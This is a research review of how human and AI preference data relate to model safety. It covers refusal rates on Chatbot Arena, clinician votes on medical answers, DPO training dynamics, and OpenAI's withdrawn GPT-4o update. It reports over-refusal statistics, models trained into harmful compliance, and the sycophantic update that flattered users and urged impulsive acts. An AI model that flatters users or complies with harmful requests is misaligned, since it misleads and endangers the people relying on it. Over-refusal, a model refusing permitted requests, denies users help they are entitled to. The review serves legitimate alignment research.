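The guidelines for the two datasets also differ. The BeaverTails guidelines tell annotators to disregard correctness as well as safety when they rank helpfulness, while the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines put accuracy first. In one PKU-SafeRLHF example, a user wants to capture a Florida panther. One answer describes the use of tranquillisers, and the other warns that the animal is endangered and that capturing it has legal consequences. The guidelines count the warning as the correct answer, so an annotator who followed this example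 would rank the safe answer as more helpful. But the same guidelines also say that safety often conflicts with accuracy and detail, and that a perfectly accurate answer about making a bomb would be very unsafe.

GPT-4 may have influenced the PKU-SafeRLHF rankings as well. It suggested safety labels and wrote an analysis of each answer, and Ji and colleagues showed both to the annotators who ranked the answers. GPT-4 tends to rate harmful answers as unhelpful. When Kim and colleagues used it as a judge, it scored a detailed list of scams 1 or 2 out of 10 for helpfulness and an answer that suggested legal ways to earn money between 8 and 10. If its comments affected the helpfulness rankings, PKU-SafeRLHF would contain fewer conflicting pairs than human judgement alone would have produced.

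The correlation between the two rankings probably also depends on whether the answers in a pair are safe. When both answers are refusals, the fuller one ranks higher for both helpfulness and safety under the guidelines. In one of their examples, a user asks how to hurt someone with sulphuric acid. A refusal that explains the danger and tells the user what to do after skin contact is more informative and safer than "Sorry, I can't help you". When both answers are harmful, extra detail tends to make an answer more helpful but also more dangerous. The two rankings should therefore mostly agree in pairs of safe answers and often disagree in pairs of unsafe ones. Since pairs of unsafe answers became much rarer over the three rounds of Safe RLHF, the overall correlation could have risen considerably without any change in how annotators judged.

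### Conflicts by category of harm

None of the papers breaks conflicting pairs down by category of harm. This would be easy in principle, since only the unsafe answer in a mixed pair has any categories, but many unsafe answers belong to more than one. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, so a breakdown would count many conflicts under both. BeaverTails also has few examples of child abuse or animal abuse, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, so any percentage for those categories would be unreliable.

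The examples in the papers suggest that conflicts are most common when the user wants instructions, such as for theft, drugs or hacking. In those cases the details that make an answer useful also make it harmful. Other unsafe answers are of little use to the user. In one example from the BeaverTails guidelines, a user asks whether drink-driving is illegal, and the answer says that it is but advises driving slowly "when you do". A safe answer would be at least as helpful.

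Some unsafe answers are also refusals. When Dai and colleagues asked an early version of their model about the ideal murder weapon, its response began and ended with a refusal but discussed knives and guns in between. An annotator could reasonably rank a clear refusal with an explanation above this response on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Provocative prompts and weak models

All BeaverTails prompts came from collections meant to test or break a model's safety, and most PKU-SafeRLHF prompts came from models instructed to write harmful questions. Most chatbot users don't ask such questions, so in ordinary conversations nearly all pairs would contain two safe answers, and conflicting pairs would make up a much smaller share. We can't infer from this whether the unsafe answer would be preferred more or less often in pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer.

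The models were also unusually likely to give unsafe answers. Ji and colleagues chose not to use finished chat models for PKU-SafeRLHF, partly so that other researchers could follow every step of the training. Even in 2023, annotators judged nearly all of GPT-3.5's answers to 140 harmful prompts safe. A dataset built with such a model would contain few obvious mixed pairs, where one answer refuses and the other explains how to commit a crime. More of its mixed pairs would probably involve subtler problems, such as poor advice, and the figures from Alpaca may not reliably predict which answer people would prefer in those.

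The researchers added to the problem by generating the BeaverTails answers at a temperature of 1.5. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. When the researchers later tested a model they had trained to be safer, it still gave some unsafe answers at a temperature of 1.0 but was much safer at 0.001. BeaverTails therefore includes some unsafe answers that Alpaca would seldom have given at an ordinary temperature.

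A helpfulness ranking that ignores safety doesn't show which answer people would want a model to give. The overall preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF would be a better guide, but the papers don't report how often those preferences favoured an unsafe answer over a safe one.

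## Do users and clinicians vote for the safer answer?

The annotators of BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF followed detailed guidelines about safety. Visitors to a public voting site simply pick the answer they like better, and when one answer is a refusal on ethical grounds, they usually pick the other. Clinicians who compare medical answers rarely prefer the one they consider more harmful, although they often rate the two as equally harmless.

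### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one or declare a tie. The votes come without safety labels, so researchers have studied refusals instead. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 single-prompt comparisons. Pasch excluded longer conversations, about 14% of the original data, partly because some of those users may have been trying to get around a model's safeguards.

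To find refusals, Pasch searched for pairs containing phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "as an AI model", labelled 3,500 answers from these pairs by hand, and trained a classifier on the labels. In an *ethical refusal*, the model declines a request as illegal, harmful or inappropriate. In a *technical refusal*, it declines because it lacks the ability or information, for example when a user asks for the current gold price. In a *disclaimer*, it mentions an ethical or technical reservation but attempts the task. Everything else counts as a normal answer.

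The classifier was 88% accurate on held-out answers. Its errors probably make refusals look more popular than they are, because normal answers misclassified as refusals win about as often as other normal answers.

Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of all answers. They won 8% of their comparisons, lost 51% and tied 41%, while normal answers won 36%, lost 33% and tied 31%. Against normal answers, ethical refusals won 4% of the time and technical refusals won 13%. After Pasch adjusted for which models were being compared, the length of the answers and how closely they matched the prompt, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by 21.

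The penalty for refusing was smaller when the request was plainly risky. Of the prompts that had drawn an ethical refusal, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 796 and did not flag the other 1,859. Refusals won 11% and lost 43% of the comparisons on flagged prompts, compared with 7% and 55% on the rest. On prompts the tool flagged as requests for help with something illicit, refusals won 15% and lost 34%. The results for the other categories should be read with more caution because the published percentages for sexual and violent prompts are identical, which may be a copying error.

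Users may be less tolerant of these refusals than the figures suggest. Ties were also more common on flagged prompts (45% against 38%), probably because the other model refused more often too. When both models refuse, a refusal wins unless the user calls a tie. This raises the win rate for refusals even if users like them no better.

An increase of one standard deviation in length also raised an ethical refusal's win rate by 9 points, and a similar increase in how closely the refusal matched the prompt raised the rate by 1.6 points. Longer refusals often include an explanation or an alternative, but Pasch did not measure whether these did.

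### How AI judges treat the same refusals

In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch had two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, choose the better answer in the same pairs. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama, nearly four times as often as with users. Part of the increase is due to the models calling far fewer ties, which gave every type of answer more wins. The table below therefore leaves out ties. I calculated its percentages from Pasch's win and loss rates.

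| Type of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Technical disclaimer | 43% | 47% | 45% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

Both judge models' preferences resemble users' except on ethical refusals, which users penalise more than technical refusals and the judges penalise less. Pasch suggests that this is because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the models then favour the same behaviour when judging other models' responses. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 Turbo treated an apology as a sign of safety, but Pasch couldn't test the explanation without being able to examine how the judges were trained.

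A developer who replaces user votes with AI verdicts will therefore get preference pairs in which refusals win more often. Even so, GPT-4o chose the other answer over the refusal in 62% of the comparisons where it picked a winner. Many of those refusals may have been unnecessary, and even a judge that prioritized safety would have reason to vote against them.

### What votes reward in seven datasets

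Pasch decided in advance to look at refusals. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find out what people prefer without choosing the features beforehand. It has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's, then train a small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the difference. The network has 32 features available but uses only about four for each pair.
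2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results correlate with the feature.
3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when the difference in length stays the same.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to votes from LMArena, Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, two collections of conversations about values and contested topics (PRISM and Community Alignment), HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, and the preference data for the open model Tulu 3. They removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics problems. On LMArena, the features predicted votes almost as well as a reward model trained on the full text, scoring 0.700 compared with 0.716 on a scale where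 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A dataset can show whether people prefer safer answers only if its answers differ in safety. In Community Alignment, one model wrote all the answers to a prompt, with instructions to express different values. The answers differ in what they recommend, and refusal isn't among the features. In three of the other datasets, people had clear preferences about refusals or harmful content.

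| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate descriptions | −14 points | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 points | 27% |
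| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives practical advice on committing or hiding wrongdoing | −30 points | 19% |

LMArena voters disliked refusals, which affected their votes more than any other feature did. These votes come from later data releases than Pasch's and include newer models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so this dislike was not limited to older models. However, raters in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF preferred refusals.

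Movva and colleagues used a version of PKU-SafeRLHF that has one overall preference per pair of answers instead of separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. These preferences are strongly against unsafe answers. The method measures features of the answers, not safety labels, so it doesn't give the exact share of pairs where the preference conflicts with the safety judgement.

The raters' roles probably explain much of the difference between the datasets. A visitor to LMArena writes the prompt and wants an answer. An annotator for PKU-SafeRLHF usually judges answers to a question that a language model wrote, has no use for those answers, and has guidelines that describe harm in detail. If a developer combined the two datasets, one would train the reward model to score refusals low and the other would train it to score them high.

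The votes also affect public rankings of models. Movva and colleagues reversed users' choices in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then recalculated the leaderboard. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. A reward model trained on the votes after these reversals was also much better at recognising safe answers.

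### Are users voting for harm?

A user who votes against a refusal may want something harmful, or may have asked a harmless question that the model should have answered. Pasch's figures imply that ethical refusals lost about 340 comparisons on prompts the moderation tool flagged and about 1,020 on the others. If the tool was right about every prompt, roughly three-quarters of the votes against ethical refusals came from people whose requests were acceptable. Pasch mentions light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games as examples of such requests.

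OpenAI's moderation system isn't very reliable. It missed most of the unsafe answers in PKU-SafeRLHF, although the version Pasch used had categories for illicit requests and may have caught more. Some of the 1,859 prompts it didn't flag were probably harmful. When users voted against refusing a flagged prompt, the answer they chose may still have been a safe one that gave general information or redirected the user.

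Technical refusals have nothing to do with safety, yet they lower an answer's chance of winning by 21 points, more than half the penalty for ethical refusals. Much of the dislike of ethical refusals may therefore be disappointment at getting no answer. The other 16 points could come from users wanting the forbidden content, or from their resenting being lectured or suspected of bad intentions, and votes alone can't separate these motives.

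Movva and colleagues have more direct evidence that some users want the content itself. They removed every pair in which either answer explicitly refused, which was 8.8% of the LMArena data, and answers that avoided sexual descriptions still lost votes to the same extent. Annoyance at explicit refusals therefore can't account for the effect.

They also read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that the refusals there were correct responses to toxic requests, while the other answers often contained unsafe material. Users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. These extreme cases may not represent the other pairs. The feature appeared in 16% of pairs, nearly twice the share that contained an explicit refusal, so it must also have picked up evasive or incomplete answers.

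The four examples in the paper are all requests for fiction. One user wanted a comic script about a cartoon character's indigestion, and another wanted an interview with a plane-crash survivor who appears to have eaten her companions. The other two wanted stories with sexual themes. Some of this material breaks most developers' rules, but none of it resembles a plan for a robbery or a bomb. A preference for tasteless or explicit fiction is weak evidence of how the same people would vote on dangerous instructions. Pasch's results for illicit requests are closer to that case. Refusals won about 31% of those comparisons, excluding ties.

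People also choose what to ask. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses LMArena data to estimate a discrete choice model, a statistical model of how people pick from a set of options, of which the Bradley–Terry formula is a simple example. The model covers both the decision to write a risky prompt and the choice between answers when a chatbot may refuse. People who write risky prompts are not a random sample of users, and they have more reason than most to dislike a refusal.

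Kireyev and Vitorino found that proprietary models gave better answers and held larger market shares, but also refused more often, so weaker open-source models could compete for the risky prompts that stronger models declined. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, the open-source models would lose this advantage, and the market could become more concentrated. In these results, a model's share of votes depends on both the quality of its answers and how often it refuses, so a low win rate on risky prompts doesn't mean the model is worse or less safe.

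Some researchers try to separate justified refusals from mistaken ones before they use this kind of feedback. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on everyday conversations, uses a language model to check each refusal against the user's request. A refusal counts as correct if the request was harmful and as false if it was harmless. These labels depend on what the model classifies as harmful, but they prevent a user's annoyance at a justified refusal from being treated the same as annoyance at a mistaken one.

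People who rate answers outside a voting site also care about how a model declines. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports a user study in which the way the model responded explained 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, while the intent behind the request explained 0.04%. Direct refusals got the worst reactions. Partial compliance, where the model answers some of the request, got reactions closest to those for full compliance. If people barely take intent into account, their ratings can't reliably show whether a refusal was justified. The published version of the paper also tested six reward models and found that they undervalued partial compliance.

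### Trust ratings and overall votes

In HUMAINE, a study by the research recruitment company Prolific, participants talk to two anonymous models about any subject, compare them on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and ethics, and choose a winner. *The State of HUMAINE* covers 51 models and 50,769 votes with a clear winner, cast by 23,707 people in the United Kingdom and the United States up to June 2026.

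In about 17% of these votes, the losing model did better on at least one of the four qualities. That is an upper limit on how often people chose a model they trusted less, because trust is only one of the four. Prolific doesn't report a separate rate for votes that went against the trust rating, but they were concentrated in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion.

Even a separate rate would be weak evidence about safety. A single factor explained 65% of the variation in participants' ratings, so people seem to form one general impression and repeat it under each heading. The ratings would then agree with the overall vote even if participants had hardly thought about trust. The four headings also came from research on ordinary use. In the pilot study described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), 514 people did six everyday tasks, such as planning meals and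 finding gifts, which gave them few chances to see a dangerous answer.

Prolific's data show that people can trust an answer and still prefer another. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, scored highest for trustworthiness but finished in the bottom half of the overall ranking. Prolific also found that flattering answers won slightly more often after adjusting for model strength, and that answers with well-judged expressions of uncertainty won slightly less often. In a conversation about medicine or law, unwarranted confidence can be a safety problem even if the answer breaks no content rule.

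### When clinicians vote

In medicine, an answer is more likely to be dangerous because it is wrong than because the model agreed to a forbidden request. *Preferred, Not Safer*, by Elhassan and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL, examines 26,804 votes on answers from 13 models. More than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries compared the answers on the MOOVE platform without knowing which models had written them. The prompts ranged from short factual questions to detailed patient cases.

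The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 or −2 means the answer could mislead or endanger a patient. For 5,168 votes, about a fifth of the total, the researchers had all the data they needed, including the voting clinician's ratings of both answers. They concluded from these data and the model rankings that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety.

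They report that the preferred answer was less harmless than the other in 4.0% of votes and no more harmless in 46.0%. The second figure includes the first, so the two answers tied on harmlessness in 42.0% of votes. The preferred answer was safer in the remaining 54.0%. The table below shows the same subtraction for the other criteria.

| Criterion | Preferred answer rated higher | Equal | Preferred answer rated lower | Higher, where ratings differ |
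|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |

When a clinician rated one answer as less harmful than the other, the vote went to that answer about 93% of the time. Clinicians chose the more harmful answer in 4% of all votes, compared with the 29% expected from random voting. In 42% of votes, neither answer was safer, so even clinicians who cared only about harmlessness would have chosen an answer that was no safer than the other. The 46.0% that Elhassan and colleagues report is only four points above this minimum.

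Some of the 4.0% may not involve an unsafe answer. If a clinician preferred an answer scored +1 to one scored +2, the pair counts as contradicting safety, although both answers were good. The share of pairs with a real conflict is therefore at most 4.0% and probably lower.

A strong reason for doubting the 93% is that the same clinician cast the vote and gave the scores, so the two are not independent. Someone who likes an answer for its clear explanation may score it generously on everything, as HUMAINE participants seem to do. Agreement between one clinician's vote and another clinician's harmlessness score would probably be lower. The clinicians agreed with each other only moderately about harmlessness, and less about accuracy.

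These votes also don't show how clinicians feel about refusals. Only about 1.5% to 5% of answers were refusals, depending on how the researchers divided the data, and refusals explained almost none of the variation in votes. With so few refusals, even a strong dislike of them would have had little effect on the total. The clinicians' results therefore don't contradict those from Chatbot Arena, where the central issue is whether the model answers at all.

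### Surface features and safety

Elhassan and colleagues also tested which features of an answer best predict the vote. They fitted separate logistic regressions for three groups of features and measured each one's fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features do no better than chance and 1 if they predict every vote with certainty.

| Features | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Safety: accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
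| Surface: length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Behaviour: refusing, or referring the user elsewhere | 0.0002 |
| All features together | 0.731 |

Surface features did slightly better than safety ratings. The researchers interpret this as a sign that clinicians reward answers that look good, but the two groups of measures overlap heavily. The full model, which uses both, scores 0.731. Adding surface features to the safety ratings raises the score by 0.180, and adding safety ratings to the surface features raises it by 0.143. The remaining 0.408, more than half of the total, comes from information that the two groups share.

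Completeness may also be more than a surface feature. An answer about chest pain that leaves out the signs of a heart attack is dangerous because it is incomplete. The clinicians rated clarity and completeness themselves, so their general impression of an answer could also have influenced those scores. Length is the only clearly superficial measure in the group, and the study doesn't report how well length alone predicts votes.

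Preferred answers tended to be longer. Elhassan and colleagues report that 49.7% of ratings of longer answers indicated a harmlessness failure, against 22.6% for shorter ones, which would make a preference for length risky. But these figures are hard to reconcile with the study's results for individual models. No listed model has a harmlessness failure rate above 18.0%, and an average over the same ratings could hardly be higher than the rate for every model. Longer answers also won more often in Pasch's data, but Prolific found a very slight disadvantage for them.

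### Do the preferred models make fewer harmful errors?

The researchers also argue from a comparison of whole models. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn votes into a preference score for each model, and compared it with how often clinicians gave the model a failing score for harmlessness. OpenAI's GPT-OSS had the highest preference score and also the highest failure rate, at 18.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-highest preference score and a failure rate of 7.2%, while Llama 3.3 had the second-lowest preference score and a failure rate of 6.8%.

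The figures published for this comparison are inconsistent. A chart caption gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, or −0.64 when calculated from ranks. Recalculating both from the results table, which lists 12 of the 13 models, gives about −0.06. A misplaced decimal point might explain the first figure, though the missing model could also have affected the results. According to the text, some of the most preferred models had negative average harmlessness scores, but every average in the table is positive.

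The difference matters because a correlation of −0.61 between preference scores and failure rates would mean that preferred models were usually safer, the opposite of the study's claim. A correlation near zero supports the claim that the ranking is a poor guide to harmlessness. With only 12 models, however, the margin of error runs from roughly −0.6 to +0.5, so a fairly strong relationship in either direction remains possible.

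The models also answered different questions. Models that can process images more often received difficult image cases, including electrocardiograms, where 89.9% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness. A model with many such cases will have a high failure rate even if it usually beats its opponent. Without the five models that have results for image tasks, the correlation across the remaining seven is 0.22, but seven models are too few to show much.

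This can explain why preference and safety agree so well in individual votes but not in the model ranking. Each vote compares two answers to the same case, while the failure rates average over different cases. Researchers would need to give every model the same questions to find out whether preferred models are safer. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed and warn against using their table to compare models directly.

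They also recalculated the preference ranking after reversing any vote in which the clinician had given the losing answer a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy. Several models changed places, but this doesn't show widespread conflict, because at most 6.1% of the fully rated votes qualified for reversal. Many neighbouring models had nearly equal preference scores, so a small number of votes could change their order.

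The ECG cases are better evidence for the researchers' conclusion than the correlation is. If two models misread an ECG, a clinician can prefer the clearer or less mistaken answer, and the model that gave it gains a point in the ranking. The clinician may have correctly chosen the safer answer, but a patient who relied on that answer could still come to harm.

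## What does training on preferences alone do to safety?

Training on preferences alone tends to make a model safer if raters prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, and less safe if they prefer the unsafe ones. In the most direct test, a model trained on helpfulness preferences answered 14.5% of dangerous prompts safely, while one trained on harmlessness rankings from the same dataset answered 81.5% safely. DPO can also make a model refuse less often even when every preferred answer is a refusal, and a model rewarded for users' approval can learn to flatter or deceive them.

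### How a conflicting pair changes the model

DPO trains a model in small steps, each of which changes its parameters $\theta$ in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For a single preference pair, that direction is

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\, s\, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big), \qquad s = \frac{\rho(y_l)^\beta}{\rho(y_w)^\beta + \rho(y_l)^\beta}.$$

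$\nabla_\theta$ gives the change in the parameters that would most quickly increase the quantity after it. One term pushes the probability of the preferred answer up, the other pushes that of the dispreferred answer down, and $s$ sets the strength of both. $s$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the dispreferred one. With $\beta = 1$, it is 0.2 once training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the dispreferred one.

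This formula does not include safety labels, so when a rater prefers an unsafe answer to a refusal, training pushes the model towards the unsafe answer as strongly as it would have pushed it towards the refusal if the rater had chosen that.

Most datasets contain mixed pairs of both kinds, which push the model in opposite directions, and even a narrow majority of one kind can have a large effect. Suppose the reference model refuses a request 90% of the time and gives instructions 10% of the time, and raters prefer the instructions in 60% of comparisons. By the formula for the best policy, the trained model would give instructions 14% of the time with $\beta = 1$, but 87% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Kim and colleagues use. If raters preferred the instructions in only 40% of comparisons, the model would give them 0.2% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. Real training usually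 stops well short of this optimum, but it moves in the same direction.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general result about training against a reward model. The paper studies sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief, but the argument works for any yes-or-no trait, including being unsafe. Light training makes the trait more common if the reference model's answers with the trait earn a higher average reward than its answers without it. Only comparisons between an answer with the trait and an answer without it can create this gap. The effect is small if the reference model almost never shows the trait, because there is little to amplify. Under heavier training, a few bad answers with very high rewards can reverse the result.

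The strength of each preference matters as well as the number of wins. Suppose an unsafe answer is compared with ten equally common safe ones. It gets 60% of the votes against each of nine, but only 2% against the tenth. The unsafe answer wins nine of the ten comparisons, yet its average reward advantage is slightly negative, so light training would make it a little rarer. The share of conflicting pairs is therefore not quite enough to predict what training will do.

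### Three runs on the same dataset

Kim and colleagues directly tested the effect of different preferences. They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 27,000 training pairs, and used the result as the reference model for three DPO runs. The first run used the helpfulness preferences. The second used the same preferences without the pairs in which the preferred answer was unsafe. The third used the harmlessness rankings.

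They then tested the models on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the answers. The models also answered held-out prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, where a cost model judged safety and a reward model scored helpfulness. On the helpfulness scale, the reference model scores 0 and the first run scores 10. The *harmless ratio* is the share of a model's answers that the judge rates safe.

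| Training data | Harmless ratio on XSTest | Over-refusal on XSTest | Harmless ratio on PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences | 14.5% | 0% | 38.6% | 10.0 |
| Helpfulness preferences, unsafe winners deleted | 26.5% | 0.4% | 50.5% | 9.0 |
| Harmlessness rankings | 81.5% | 4% | 76.8% | 1.0 |

Training on helpfulness preferences made the model less safe, but most of its unsafe behaviour was there from the start, so the 14.5% doesn't reflect the effect of DPO alone. The XSTest results don't include the reference model, but Kim and colleagues compared it with the others on PKU-SafeRLHF, using an older cost model. By that measure, 45% of the reference model's answers were safe. Training on helpfulness preferences reduced this to 36%, and training on harmlessness rankings raised it to 73%.

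### Why deleting unsafe winners helps so little

After training without the pairs whose winning answer was unsafe, 49% of the model's answers were safe according to the same older cost model, less than four percentage points more than the reference model's. Deleting those pairs stopped the training from encouraging harmful answers but added nothing to discourage them.

The invented set of 100 pairs used earlier shows why. Deleting every pair with an unsafe winner removes the 35 pairs of unsafe answers and the 10 conflicting pairs. Of the 55 that remain, 40 compare two safe answers, and only 15 train the model to choose a safe answer over an unsafe one. Deletion adds no new pairs of this kind. Ranking the original 100 pairs by harmlessness would provide 25 of them, plus 35 pairs in which the less harmful of two unsafe answers wins.

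The deletion also leaves only the mixed pairs in which the safe answer was the more helpful one, so training never includes a case where the model should give up some helpfulness for safety. A model trained to be helpful is most likely to go wrong in those cases.

Another experiment by Kim and colleagues supports this explanation. They added a term to the DPO loss that depends on the safety labels. At the strongest setting they tried, the term at least doubles the push on mixed pairs in which the safe answer is preferred and nearly eliminates it on conflicting pairs. The term raised the harmless ratio of the model trained on helpfulness preferences from 38.6% to 51.6% on PKU-SafeRLHF, about the same as after deletion, so nearly half of the answers were still unsafe. In the harmlessness run, where every mixed pair should favour the safe answer, it raised the ratio from 76.8% to 93.9%.

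### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss can fall even if both answers become less likely, as long as the dispreferred answer's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

Suppose a model can respond to a dangerous prompt in three ways, and the preference pair contains two refusals.

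| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred refusal | 60% | 40% |
| Dispreferred refusal | 30% | 5% |
| Harmful instructions | 10% | 55% |

The preferred refusal has fallen to two-thirds of its original probability and the rejected one to one-sixth, so the ratio of the first to the second has quadrupled. With $\beta = 1$, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.22, which looks like successful training, but the model's refusal rate has fallen from 90% to 45%.

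Razin and colleagues produced the same effect with one-word answers to a single prompt. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that gained most were variants such as lowercase "yes".

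Their explanation is based on the vector a model has for each word, a list of numbers that partly reflects the word's meaning. A DPO step moves the model's internal state towards the vector for the preferred word and away from the vector for the other. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the two vectors are similar, and much of what they share cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No" and can point towards a word with the opposite meaning. With longer answers, the effect also depends on how similar the model's internal states are as it processes the two answers.

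Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models to refuse dangerous requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model ranked refusals above answers that complied. Because the models were already fairly safe, more than 70% of the prompts produced two refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. These rates are for the training prompts, but the drops on held-out prompts were similar. The training had no goal other than refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result.

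Refusals fell whether the researchers trained only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of compliant answers. Pairs that tie on safety can therefore make a model less safe, even though they don't show which answer is safer. The risk may grow as a model improves. In the third round of Safe RLHF, for example, 83% of the pairs contained two safe answers. Dai and colleagues used reinforcement learning, but a developer who applied DPO to similar data would be training mostly on ties.

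Choosing pairs whose answers differ clearly can avoid the problem. Razin and colleagues measured how similar the model's internal states were for the two answers in each pair, and kept the 5% of pairs with the least similar states. Training on those pairs raised the refusal rate. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled answers from various models caused no displacement.

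### Why a growing margin can mislead

In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) use DPO's gradient to identify two limits that apply even when the contrast between a refusal and a harmful answer is clear. First, $s$ shrinks as the safe answer's lead over the harmful one grows, so once the lead is large, training almost stops making the safe answer more likely, even if it is still unlikely. Second, the loss doesn't directly penalise harmful answers outside the training data, and a training step that separates the two known answers can make some of these others more likely.

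The first limit matters more for long answers, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time. Suppose a harmful answer has 200 tokens. If training makes each token 22% less likely, the whole answer becomes about $e^{50}$ times less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, both the loss and $s$ are then below 0.01, even if the refusal is no more likely than before. The model has learned to avoid that particular answer, but may still give the same harmful instructions in other words.

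Zhao, Cai and colleagues propose replacing the DPO loss with two losses. The first trains the model to refuse, including after it has begun a harmful answer. Its training signal towards refusal doesn't weaken as the gap between the refusal and the harmful answer grows. The second makes known harmful answers less likely.

Experimental evidence also suggests that a larger reward margin between the two answers need not mean a safer model. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the prompt reduced the model's uncertainty about what to write for each answer. They then split 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF into a half where this figure was similar for both answers and a half where it differed more. DPO on the less balanced half produced the larger reward margin but worse safety results. With Mistral-7B, the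 more balanced half did better by a small amount, 1.28 points on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful compliance, and 4 points on XSTest.

### When user approval is the reward

Developers can also collect preferences from users, for example through a chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

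The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and neither account separates the effect of the thumbs data from the effects of the other changes.

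OpenAI's tests did not catch the model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users liked the new model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious requests, and none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. User approval had become part of both the reward and the case for release, so a fault that users liked could get through both training and the release decision. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before release and block a model over its behaviour even if users respond well.

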